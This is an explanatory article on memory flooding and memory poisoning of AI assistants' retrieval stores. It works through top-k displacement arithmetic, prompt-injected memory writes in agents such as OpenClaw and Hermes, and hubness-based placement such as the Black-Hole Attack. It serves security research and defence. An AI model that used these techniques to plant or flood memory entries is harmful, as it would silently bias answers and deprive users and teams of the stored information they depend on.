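# Memory flooding: burying an AI assistant's memories under similar, low-value content

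## How an assistant's memory works and what it means to flood it

Memory flooding is an attack on an AI assistant's memory. Many assistants built on language models save notes, past conversations and documents in a memory store. When someone asks a question, the assistant retrieves a few of these saved items, called entries, and uses them to answer. This kind of assistant is called a retrieval-augmented assistant. Because it retrieves so few entries per question, an attacker who adds enough material on the same topic may be able to keep older, legitimate entries from reaching the model, even though they remain in the store.

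For example, a purchasing team might share one assistant. Over two years, the assistant's memory has accumulated 20 genuine entries about one supplier, covering deliveries, a price negotiation, a site visit and two quality complaints. Six of them mention late shipments. When a new colleague asks whether the supplier delivers on time, the answer depends on which entries the assistant fetches. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that when sessions, users or services share one memory, such as an organisation's knowledge base, a single bad entry can influence many later tasks.

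### From a saved note to an answer

Entries reach the store in several ways. A team member may tell the assistant to remember that the supplier has moved its warehouse. The assistant may also extract facts on its own from a conversation it summarises or an email it reads. Or someone may upload documents, which the system typically cuts into passages and stores separately, so a forty-page contract can become dozens of entries. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, also include memory that one agent passes to another. Their security question at this stage is whether the system checks who is writing, or lets outside text into memory as though the user had endorsed it.

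On saving an entry, the system runs its text through an embedding model, which turns the text into a long list of numbers, the embedding. Texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The colleague's question goes through the same model, and the system then compares the question's embedding with that of every entry, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_q, v_i) = \frac{v_q^\top v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

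Here $v_q$ is the embedding of the question and $v_i$ that of entry $i$. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question about on-time delivery has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). An entry recording a late shipment, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note about parking at the supplier's depot, at (1, 0), scores 0.8. The system retrieves the k entries with the highest scores, a method called top-k retrieval. Each of the k places is a slot. The language model then receives the text of those entries along with the question and uses them to write its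 answer.

With k set to 5, the assistant fetches 5 of the 20 supplier entries and leaves the other 15 unread. This is normal operation and doesn't require an attacker.

The score measures only closeness. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) multiplies the cosine by a weight between 0 and 1 for each memory's importance, and notes that conventional systems in effect set every weight to 1. In those systems, an entry's truth, author and usefulness don't affect whether it gets a slot.

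Two other designs are in use. In one, a second language model reads the stored memories, or short descriptions of them, and picks those that seem relevant. In the other, the assistant puts all memories in the model's context, the text the model can see while answering. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this second design: Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its saved memory into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, at the start of each session. The paper contrasts Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, which searches its memory only when it calls a search tool.

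In practice, an agent can evidently combine these designs. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 version of OpenClaw that loads one curated memory file at the start of a session and keeps daily notes in separate files.

What a flood has to use up depends on how the memory is designed. Top-k retrieval returns a fixed number of memories, so a flood would have to fill those slots. When all memories go into context, the limit is their total length. Hermes, for example, condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, less than a page, so a flood would presumably do its damage by causing genuine notes to be summarised repeatedly. If a model selects the memories, the effect is harder to predict, because an entry has to seem relevant to that model as well as be similar to the question. The purchasing team's assistant uses top-k retrieval, the design in which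 flooding is easiest to explain.

### What counts as flooding

Suppose someone adds 200 entries to the team's store that mention the supplier and its deliveries but contain almost no information about either. This is low-signal content, which matches the topic but does little to help answer a question. Any one entry would look harmless to a person who came across it. But an empty remark about delivery dates can lie closer to a question about delivery dates than a detailed record of one late shipment in March, because the record also covers pallets, a port strike and a credit note.

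The late-shipment record keeps the same score but drops in rank. If it falls below kth place, it loses its slot, though it remains in the store. Losing a slot this way is called displacement. Memory flooding means adding many low-signal entries on similar topics to displace legitimate ones.

With k slots, an honest entry that ranks r-th for a question (r ≤ k) keeps its slot until k − r + 1 new entries score above it. If there are five slots, one new entry can displace the honest entry in fifth place, and five can displace all the honest entries if they all score above the best one. However, 200 new entries displace nothing if they all score below the fifth honest entry.

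So added entries matter only if they rank above the honest ones, and views differ on how hard that is to achieve. One view is that adding enough entries is sufficient. Another is that targeting matters more, so a few well-aimed entries work better than thousands of careless ones. A third, less worried view is that when a store already holds plenty of honest material on a topic, few added entries will reach the top.

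An attacker can benefit from this without lying. If routine chatter takes the slots of the six entries on late shipments, the model receives frequent mentions of the supplier and no complaints. Its answer to the new colleague may well be that the memory store shows no sign of delivery problems. A competitor could instead bury the good reports and leave the complaints retrievable, but that takes more care, because the flood has to be similar to some honest entries and different from others.

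Memory flooding is a form of memory poisoning, which covers any attack that plants harmful entries in a memory store, whether few or many. Most research on memory poisoning concerns attacks that plant only a few entries. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed one interaction with an assistant to plant a record that steered its later answers on a chosen topic. The record pairs topical cues, which get it fetched, with a command that dictates the output. *ER-MIA* (2026) reports that a small number of adversarial memories can severely impair an assistant's reasoning across many types of question. Attacks like these take effect when the model reads the planted text, whereas a flood entry takes effect as soon as it occupies the slot, regardless of how the model interprets it.

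Flooding also differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page or document and relies on the model to obey it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes that weakness to data and instructions reaching a language model through the same channel. A flood needs no command, so a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands has nothing to find.

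A flooded assistant still answers questions, so the user may not notice a problem. Other attacks can make a retrieval-augmented system refuse to answer, in some cases with a single "blocker" document, but the user can see the refusal.

### Denial of integrity

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they damage. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines the usual three. Confidentiality means keeping information from unauthorised people, integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

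The flooded store shows no obvious breach under those definitions. Nobody has read anything they should not have. An administrator who compares the 20 honest entries with last month's backup finds them all intact, and the assistant answers at its normal speed. Yet the colleague has heard nothing about six late shipments.

"Denial of integrity" is a name for this condition, in which the system still answers but no longer draws on a fair sample of what it has stored. The phrase echoes denial of service, in which an attacker uses up a limited resource until a service stops responding. Here the limited resource is the k slots, and the system keeps responding after they are used up.

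It is debatable whether the condition needs its own name. NIST defines an integrity violation in generative AI as forcing a system to misperform and produce output that suits the attacker, and its examples include suppressing or hiding information sources. Flooding fits that description, although the attacks NIST discusses there work through hidden instructions. Lin and colleagues instead classify access to legitimate memory under availability, so a displaced entry would be an availability failure affecting that entry rather than the whole assistant.

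Both readings are defensible, and "denial of integrity" draws on both. The name has one practical use: the two older words suggest watching for downtime and tampered records, and a team that watched only for those would miss a flood.

Neither "memory flooding" nor "denial of integrity" is an established research term, so the evidence has to come from related work. Some of it covers memory poisoning or corpus poisoning, where attackers plant documents in the collection that a search or question-answering system draws on. The rest is mathematical work on nearest neighbours, meaning which points end up close to which others in a space with very many dimensions. Much of the poisoning work tests a handful of planted items with strong content, so applying it to hundreds of nearly empty ones is an inference.

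### Who can write to the store

Memory flooding is a threat only if outsiders can get text into the assistant's memory. The purchasing team's assistant reads the quotes, newsletters and delivery notices that the supplier sends, so the risk depends on how much of that text it keeps.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure this in OpenClaw and Hermes. They distinguish four write channels. An agent may save something because it reads text containing an instruction to do so, or because its system prompt has a standing rule to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also write to memory during compaction, when it condenses a long session to free up space. Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

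The imagined attacker can only leave text where the agent will read it, and cannot access the memory directly or pose as the user. Each of the 3,240 test cases places one payload in a document, web page, email, file or tool output. The researchers then check whether the payload reached the memory and, if so, whether it changes what the agent does in a later session.

On average, 34.25% of payloads reached OpenClaw's memory and 66.67% reached Hermes's. Of those, 17.40% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 64.70% did in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, although both agents run on the same language model. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design, because Hermes writes to memory more readily and carries everything it has saved into each new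 session.

Two of the six attack types are more relevant to flooding than the rest. One presents a plausible false fact with no instruction attached, which is the closest the benchmark comes to a bland flood entry. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of these and Hermes saved 64.50%. Injection detectors also performed poorly on payloads without instructions. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, flagged 84.44% of payloads with explicit markers and 42.50% of those without.

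The other relevant type repeats a claim across the agent's inputs, verbatim or in paraphrase, so that compaction treats the repetition as a sign of importance. It succeeded in 45.10% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.17% on Hermes. The benchmark had no matched condition without the repetition, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributed to these rates. It also leaves out stores shared by several users, like the purchasing team's.

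Zhang and colleagues studied what an agent picks up while it works unattended. OpenClaw runs at intervals to check mail, feeds and other sources, and in the version they tested, this background activity shared a session with the user's conversation. They built a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had five OpenClaw agents read posts containing false recommendations about software versions, financial products or academic papers. The posts appeared to come from a moderator, and every comment agreed with them. The user then asked the agent, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned, and asked it a related question in a new session.

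| What the user asked for | Saved (agent directed to the false post) | Saved (one false post in 20) | Misled later (directed) | Misled later (one in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 8.9% | 17.8% | 4.4% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 13.3% | 42.2% | 6.7% |
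| A request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 17.8% |

The last two columns are for agents without web search, and removing it lowered most of the figures. Each cell covers 45 combinations of five agents and nine scenarios, so the odd dip from 17.8% to 13.3% is probably a difference of two runs. The larger pattern is much firmer, with nothing false entering long-term memory unless the user asked the agent to save something. After an ordinary, well-meant request, a good deal did, and the user never had to mention the false post. Mixing the false post with 19 honest ones cut the rates by more than half, but not to zero. All of these results come from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a version of OpenClaw that its developers have since changed.

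Outside the laboratory, companies are already trying to write to the memories of other people's assistants. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the cases involved real businesses rather than criminal groups, and free tools exist for adding such buttons to a site. Microsoft counted attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

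OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten for AI agents, released in December 2025. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the category's co-lead illustrates it with a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A developer who copied a project and approved the installation of its dependencies could let a malicious payload into the assistant's persistent memory, where it affected later sessions and unrelated projects. Anthropic has since removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which closed the most trusted part of that route. Flooding would belong in the same category, but this example again involves a single payload that does harm when the assistant reads it.

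These cases show that outsiders can write to an assistant's memory, but none of them involved an attempt to fill it. MPBench used one payload per test, Zhang and colleagues used one false post, and the companies Microsoft caught sought one favourable memory per click.

Getting from one entry to 200 may be harder than repeating the trick 200 times, because several of these channels involve a judgement about what is worth keeping. An agent that saves "anything interesting" has a reason to skip the low-value text that makes up a flood. Document upload usually involves no such judgement. If the supplier sends a 300-page product manual and someone on the team adds it to the shared store, the system will split it into pieces and save them all.

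## The case that volume alone can bury memories

Suppose the supplier's manual adds 180 low-value entries about deliveries to the purchasing team's memory store, alongside the 20 genuine ones. If volume alone can bury memories, the added entries are enough to bury the genuine ones, even if they aren't cleverly written.

The number of retrieval slots, k, is fixed, so every added competitor lowers a legitimate entry's chance of getting one. As long as each added entry has some chance, however small, of outranking a legitimate one, anyone who can keep adding entries can push the legitimate entry's chance of getting a slot as low as they like. They don't need to know what is in the store or how the question will be worded.

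### Equal competitors for a fixed number of slots

The arithmetic that follows is an illustration with invented numbers. It starts from the case that suits the attacker, where added entries match the question exactly as well as honest ones do, so any entry is as likely as any other to take a slot. With L honest entries and m added ones, each entry has a k/(L + m) chance of a slot. The average number of honest entries the assistant fetches is therefore

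$$E = \frac{kL}{L+m}$$

With 20 honest entries (L = 20) and ten retrieval slots (k = 10), honest entries fill all ten slots when there is no flood. After a flood adds 180 entries, honest entries fill only one slot on average (10 × 20 / 200).

Sometimes none does. The first slot goes to an added entry with probability 180/200, the second with probability 179/199, and so on through ten slots:

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{180}{200}\cdot\frac{179}{199}\cdots\frac{171}{191} \approx 0.34$$

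So for about one question in three, the model receives no honest entries. The new colleague's odds are worse, because only six of the 20 honest entries mention late shipments.

| Added entries | Honest entries fetched, on average | Chance of fetching no honest entry | Chance of fetching none of the six late-shipment entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 80 | 2 | 10% | 52% |
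| 180 | 1 | 34% | 73% |
| 380 | 0.5 | 60% | 86% |
| 1,980 | 0.1 | 90% | 97% |

Added entries crowd out a particular fact long before they crowd out the whole topic. With 80 added, the assistant still fetches at least one honest entry nine times out of ten, but about half the time it fetches none that mention a late shipment. The earliest additions have the largest effect. The first 20 halve the number of honest entries fetched, and halving it again takes another 40.

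These quantities are plausible. *MemAudit* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory systems, found a median of 190 stored entries per user in Mem0, a widely studied system. A flood of 180 entries would roughly double a store of that size.

### When the honest entry fits the question better

The assumption of equal similarity favors the argument that volume alone can bury memories. A record of a late shipment will usually score higher than filler on a question about late shipments, even if a bland remark sometimes outscores it.

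Suppose instead that filler scores follow a normal curve, each independent of the others, and that the best honest entry lies z standard deviations above their average. A share P(Z > z) of the filler then outranks it. The honest entry loses its slot once k filler entries do so, which on average takes

$$m \approx \frac{k}{P(Z>z)}$$

The table applies this to k = 10. It also includes an honest entry in tenth place, which a single higher-scoring entry displaces.

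| Honest entry's lead (z) | Share of filler that outranks it | Filler needed if it ranks first among honest entries | Filler needed if it holds the tenth slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 63 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 440 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 7,400 | 740 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 316,000 | 31,600 |

The risk of displacement rises sharply around these numbers. At z = 2, a first-ranked honest entry loses its slot about 3% of the time against 220 filler entries, 54% against 440, and more than 99% against 880.

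Whether 440 or 7,400 entries is a lot depends on how text enters the system. If the system cuts each page into two pieces, a 300-page manual yields 600 entries, so one upload is enough for z = 2. Reaching z = 3 takes about twelve manuals, and z = 4 takes more than 500. An attack can go from easy to impractical over two standard deviations, and the purchasing team can't use the normal curve to work out where its own records lie.

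There is good evidence that the highest similarity score among irrelevant memories rises as a store grows. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, studied assistants that bring up a memory unprompted whenever its similarity to the conversation passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that an assistant with eight irrelevant memories in its store spoke up wrongly 5% of the time. With 2,048, it did so 84–100% of the time, depending on the embedding model and the kind of cue. The irrelevant memories were ordinary conversation turns from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, so nobody had chosen them to resemble the question.

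Their theory also shows that a good match can offset volume. If scores are normally distributed, a relevant memory needs a lead of about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations to stand out among N irrelevant ones. That is 3.3 for a store of 200 and 4.5 for a store of 20,000. A hundredfold increase in filler therefore raises the required lead by little more than one standard deviation.

### Why copies are so much cheaper

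The normal-curve calculation treats every filler entry as an independent draw, but a copy has the same embedding as the original and therefore the same score. At z = 3, only about one filler text in 740 outranks the honest entry. An attacker who has such a text can save it ten times, and all ten copies will outrank the honest entry, so the flood needs only ten entries instead of about 7,400.

Copying can also fail completely, because if the chosen text scores too low, so do all 7,400 copies. The saving therefore goes to someone who can anticipate the question and choose the text accordingly, which weakens this as an argument for volume alone. Paraphrases fall somewhere in between, because their scores are close but not identical.

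Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, compared different kinds of added entry while holding their number fixed. They used 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a traveller's preference had changed, and checked whether the record of the change reached the top three. There was no attacker. With embedding-based retrieval and eight added entries, the results depended heavily on what those entries contained:

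| Eight added entries | Record of the change reached the top three |
|---|---|
| Same template and length, but no bearing on the preference | 92% |
| About unrelated people or attributes | 82% |
| Repeating the old preference | 48% |

Across four embedding models, repetition lowered retrieval of the right record by 22 to 68 percentage points. Growth alone had a much smaller effect. As the store grew to 135 memories, the share of cases in which the assistant adopted the changed preference fluctuated but fell overall from 51% to 45.5%, averaged over two retrieval methods.

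This supports the point about copies, but it fits poorly with the simplest version of the view that volume alone buries memories. The repeated entries stated a definite preference, so they strongly matched the question. The entries in the first row look most like bland filler, and they displaced very little, though a flood of eight entries is small.

### Garbled memories in Mem0 and A-mem

The published attack closest to a flood of worthless text is in *ER-MIA*, from February 2026, which takes its test questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations spread over many sessions. The researchers let a memory system store facts from a conversation as usual. They then injected one adversarial entry for each stored memory, which roughly doubled the store, and asked the questions with k = 10. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

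The attacks targeted two memory systems. Mem0 keeps a fairly flat collection of extracted facts, while A-mem writes structured notes and links them together. Two of the eight basic attacks added meaningless text, made by garbling the characters of a stored memory or shuffling its words. The other six contradicted the memory, denied it or told the model to disregard it.

| Injected entry, one per honest memory | Change in F1, Mem0 | Change in F1, A-mem |
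|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | −44.3% | −9.1% |
| Shuffled words | −38.4% | −6.3% |
| Contradiction of the memory | −50.1% | −10.1% |
| Claim that nothing is known about the subject | −72.9% | −13.9% |
| Forceful instruction to deny any knowledge | −71.5% | −27.1% |

Only the first two rows matter for volume. Garbled text can hardly persuade a model of anything, yet it removed almost half of Mem0's answer quality. It seems that text can do harm just by being similar enough to take up slots.

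Garbling and shuffling together, which injects two entries per memory, produced a reported drop of 55.3% on Mem0. That figure averages over all questions, while the table weights the four question types equally. With equal weighting, the combined drop is about 51%, so the second entry per memory added only about six points.

The slot explanation does not easily account for A-mem's result. If injected entries were as likely to be retrieved as genuine memories, genuine memories would keep five of the ten slots in either system, but A-mem lost only 9.1% of its F1. A garbled copy lies close to the memory it came from, so the ten slots may fill with roughly five pairs, each a memory and its copy. The memory that answers the question is then probably still among them.

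Mem0's much larger loss may have another cause. When new information arrives, Mem0 looks up similar memories and uses a language model to choose whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. *ER-MIA* points out that this step could alter or delete honest memories. That would be damage to the store itself rather than displacement. The two systems also used different embedding models, and the researchers didn't count how many honest entries were displaced, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from displacement.

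The results for meaningless text also come from a single small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Contradictions, denials and instructions cut the F1 of two larger models, with 20 and 27 billion parameters, by 50–74% on Mem0 and 2–22% on A-mem, but *ER-MIA* reports no results for these models with meaningless text. The attacker also needed the genuine memories, or the conversations behind them, to create the attack text. An outside supplier sending in documents would have to guess what the team had saved.

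Fetching more entries seems an obvious remedy. The researchers tried it on Mem0 with four of their attacks:

| F1 on Mem0 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.6 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Contradictions | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| False answers to the test questions | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Claims that nothing is known | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Forceful instructions | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

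A larger k didn't help against any of the four attacks. It should help against pure displacement, because doubling k in the slot formula doubles the number of honest entries fetched. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that these attacks work mainly through what the model reads. This test didn't include the garbled and shuffled texts.

Targeted false answers did far more harm to A-mem than doubling its store with garbled text, even though there were far fewer of them. When the researchers injected one false answer for each test question, F1 fell by 40.2% on A-mem and 44.1% on Mem0. They estimated that one or two such entries per question made up only about 10% of the memory.

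### Crowding without an attacker

Honest content can also push other honest content out of the top k. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) examines what happens to minority content in a shared collection as the majority grows. Its running example is film noir in a database full of ordinary crime films.

Picture a ball in embedding space, centred on the question and just large enough to reach the entry that answers it. Every majority entry inside the ball outranks the answer. If a share I of the majority falls inside, then among N majority entries about N × I outrank the answer. It drops out of the top k at around

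$$N_c = \frac{k}{I}$$

This is the formula from the normal-curve example with I in place of P(Z > z), so the threshold doesn't depend on scores following a normal curve. Ashrafi and Roth prove that past this threshold, the answer's chance of making the top k falls exponentially as N grows. This is the same abrupt change seen above between 440 and 880 entries. The proof treats majority entries as independently scattered points. Real text tends to cluster, and Ashrafi and Roth argue that this makes the collapse happen sooner.

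They then held a small minority fixed and added majority content, using standard pretrained embedding models:

- With 50 film noir plots among action, thriller and crime plots, the nearest neighbour of a noir plot was another noir plot less than 20% of the time once the majority reached about 2,000.
- With 100 newsgroup posts about Mac hardware among posts on 19 other topics, the top result was right about 20% of the time at 15,000 majority posts, down from nearly always.
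- With 100 pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora, the top result stayed almost perfect until roughly 25,000 other questions had joined the collection. At 200,000 it was right less than 60% of the time.

Fetching up to ten results instead of one helped only modestly. *RARE* (2026), which tests retrieval on financial, legal and patent documents, also reports larger drops in retrieval quality where documents are more similar.

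This is the best support for the view that volume alone can bury memories. Nobody designed the crime plots to target anything, yet they still buried the noir plots. But the crime plots were full of content, and they outnumbered the noir plots by about 40 to 1 when retrieval had collapsed. Finding that a noir plot's nearest neighbour is a crime film also isn't quite the same as failing to retrieve the only answer to a question.

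If no added entry falls inside the ball, I is zero and the formula gives no threshold, however many entries are added.

### How far meaningless bulk gets

The purest test of volume comes from Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*. They took about 7,000 real search queries and the passages that answer them, added up to 100 million random strings of letters and spaces, and counted how often at least one random string outranked the right passage.

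With their best embedding model, that happened for 2.1% of queries at 100,000 strings and 7.0% at 100 million. Across all the embedding models they trained, the figure at 100 million was 7–10%. With BM25, a traditional method that matches words, it was zero at every size, because a random string hardly ever contains the words of a query.

A thousandfold increase in random strings only tripled the rate from 2.1%. If every query had been equally exposed, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%. The random strings' embeddings lie close together in a region that overlaps with only some of the queries, so adding more strings mostly affected the same queries.

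A second test came closer to low-signal content. DPR, another embedding-based retriever of the time, reads each passage together with its article's title. Reimers and Gurevych paired random text with different kinds of title:

| Title placed on random text | Queries beaten, 100,000 entries | Queries beaten, 100 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| Any real Wikipedia title | 2.48% | 12.08% |
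| Title from the articles in the test set | 4.18% | 8.01% |

100,000 worthless passages with a relevant set of titles did about eight times as much harm as 100 million without real titles. These figures count cases where a single string outranks the right passage, but pushing that passage out of the top ten results would take ten such strings. The retrievers are also six years old, and newer ones may handle gibberish better.

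The same volume of irrelevant memories can cause an AI agent serious problems or almost none, depending on its memory system. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the relevant evidence in place while adding up to 400 irrelevant chat sessions, and measured how often an agent answered correctly within two memory lookups. With the memory system HippoRAG, success fell by 16 to 20 percentage points. With LiCoMemory, success rates for the two larger models they tested barely changed, from 78.6% to 78.5% and from 81.4% to 80.1%.

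Unrelated filler can do more harm than similar filler. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted up to five distracting sentences between the facts an agent had to remember. Retrieval-based memory degraded most when the sentences came from novels, and less when they resembled the facts.

Volume can also dilute an attacker's entries. *MemPoison* (2026) tested Mem0 and MemGPT with histories of 50, 200 and 500 records. As the histories grew, planted entries became less effective and accuracy on clean tasks fell, which is consistent with volume crowding out both honest and poisoned memories.

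Nobody seems to have published an experiment that adds hundreds of bland, on-topic entries to an assistant's store and counts how many legitimate entries lose their slots. Until someone does, extending the results from crime plots and random strings to the purchasing team's manual remains an inference.

A high volume of entries can also do harm when a store has a size limit. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) classified the failures of an agent that kept only its most recent entries. All 319 were evictions, meaning the needed entry was no longer in the store. None was a displacement, but switching to a selection method that ignored the question added 93 displacements. An attacker can get legitimate entries deleted from a store like this by adding newer ones, whether or not the new entries resemble any question.

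## The case that placement matters more than volume

Most entries in a flood are wasted. In the normal-curve example, only ten of the 440 filler entries ended up in slots, and an attacker who could write those ten directly would not need the other 430. The argument for placement over volume is that attackers often can write such entries directly, because an entry's rank depends only on where its embedding lies.

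An attacker can target one known question, or a region of embedding space that is close to a large share of all questions. Targeting a region doesn't require knowing any of the questions. Such regions exist because of hubness, a property of spaces with many dimensions.

### Why a few points become neighbours of so many others

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted, for each point in a collection, how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The counts average k because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, but they are spread more evenly in some collections than in others. A hub is a point with an unusually high count.

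The experiment used 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions, with k set to 5. The skewness in the table is 0 when the counts spread symmetrically, and it rises when a few points have very high counts. A correlation near −1 means the points closest to the average of the data have the highest counts.

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data | Correlation of count with distance from the average, uniform | Same correlation, normal |
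|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's position has almost no effect on how many other points have it as a neighbour, but by 20 dimensions, points near the middle are neighbours of very many others.

An entry placed at the centre of the others is more likely to be their nearest neighbour when there are more dimensions. Suppose every entry has d coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. A typical entry then lies about √d from the centre, and two typical entries lie about √(2d) apart. Those distances are 1.7 and 2.4 in three dimensions, and 10 and 14.1 in 100. The gap between them grows with d, but the distances between entries always vary by about 1 around their average. In three dimensions, about 2,700 out of 10,000 entries are therefore closer to a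 given entry than the centre is. In 20 dimensions, about 170 are. In 100 dimensions, there are almost certainly none, so anything placed at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of nearly every entry.

Yet hardly any real entries are near the centre, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional space is far from it. Halving a ball's radius leaves an eighth of its volume in three dimensions, but less than a billionth of a billionth in 100. In the 100-dimensional example, entries lie 10 from the centre, give or take 0.7, so one at a distance of 5 would be extremely rare. Stored text also tends to be about a specific subject, which presumably pulls it away from the average.

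Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real data sets, including gene measurements and film reviews, and found that hubs mostly gather around the centres of clusters in the data rather than around one overall centre. Hubness also depended more on the number of dimensions in which the data varies than on how many numbers represent each item. An embedding of 768 numbers may therefore produce weaker hubs than 768 independent coordinates would.

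### The Black-Hole study

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker could exploit those empty centres, using a method called the Black-Hole Attack.

They first had to deal with cosine similarity. Random normal data has no hubs under cosine, because its centre is the origin, which has no direction. Real embeddings lean to one side. Scale them all to length 1, and let c be their average and h the direction in which c points. If an entry's cosine with h is η, then its average cosine with the stored entries is exactly ‖c‖η. Since ‖c‖ is less than 1, h beats that average by

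$$\Delta = (1 - \lVert c \rVert)\,\eta$$

Li and colleagues measured a gap of 0.23 to 0.24 for three embedding models. A stored entry has to be closer than average by at least that much to outrank something placed at h.

For the attack itself, they added vectors amounting to 1% of a collection, asked up to 3,000 questions, and counted how many of the top ten results were injected vectors. Placing all of them near the centre of the whole collection captured roughly 30% of the results. They then divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and placed some vectors at the centre of each. Their summary puts the share at roughly 80%, but that figure fits only one of the three collections:

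| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE | Questions with at least one injected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 77% | 73% | 68% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 53% | 58% | 47% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 55% | 30% | 31% | 46–72% |

The middle columns are the three embedding models. Even the lowest figure, 30%, is a lot for 1% of the entries.

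The most direct published support for the placement view comes from a check by Li and colleagues. They kept the number of injected vectors at 1% and changed only how carefully they located the cluster centres. When they estimated each centre from a single stored vector, the injected vectors in effect sat next to ordinary entries and took less than 2% of the results. When they estimated the centres well, the same number of vectors took 53–77%.

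Volume still mattered, up to a point. Injecting 0.1% instead of 1% cut the share from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 15% on MS MARCO. Going from 1% to 1.5% added less than half a percentage point. Even 1% can be a large number of vectors. MS MARCO has about 8.8 million documents, so 1% is some 88,000 vectors, or nearly 30 per cluster.

Most assistants have far smaller stores, which probably favours the attacker. Li and colleagues found that the centre of a small collection is often closer to a query than any real entry is, but loses this advantage as the collection grows. The centres of clusters of about 100 entries kept the advantage at every collection size tested, for at least 74% of entries and questions under cosine. The median Mem0 user in *MemAudit* had 190 entries, about as many as two such clusters. But 1% of 190 is only two entries, which can't fill ten slots, so an attacker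 targeting a small store has to budget by the number of slots to fill.

The injected vectors also made answers worse. In LongRAG, a question-answering system, F1 fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that combine several facts.

### What the attacker needs access to

An attacker who can copy every stored embedding can calculate the centres directly. When the attacker copied only a tenth of them, injected vectors took 62% of the top ten results on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions and 19% on MS MARCO.

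Another version needs no access to the database's contents. The attacker collects questions from public data sets, runs them through the target's embedding model, and places vectors at the centres of the resulting clusters. This works because questions resemble each other in form, and their embeddings often lie somewhat apart from those of the stored documents. The planted vectors took more than 30% of the top ten results on ten of 14 collections, with a high of 98% on Climate-FEVER, a collection of claims about climate change. On HotpotQA they took 93%, compared with 77% for the version with full access to the database.

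It had little effect on the other four:

- SCIDOCS, which consists of scientific papers
- Quora, where the stored texts are themselves questions
- TREC-COVID, which covers research on COVID-19
- ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument to a given argument

In all four, the questions lie close to the stored texts, so there is no separate region to occupy. An assistant that saves past conversations may resemble Quora, since many of its saved entries contain earlier questions from the same people. A store of uploaded contracts and manuals would be more exposed. Li and colleagues didn't test an assistant's memory, so this is a guess.

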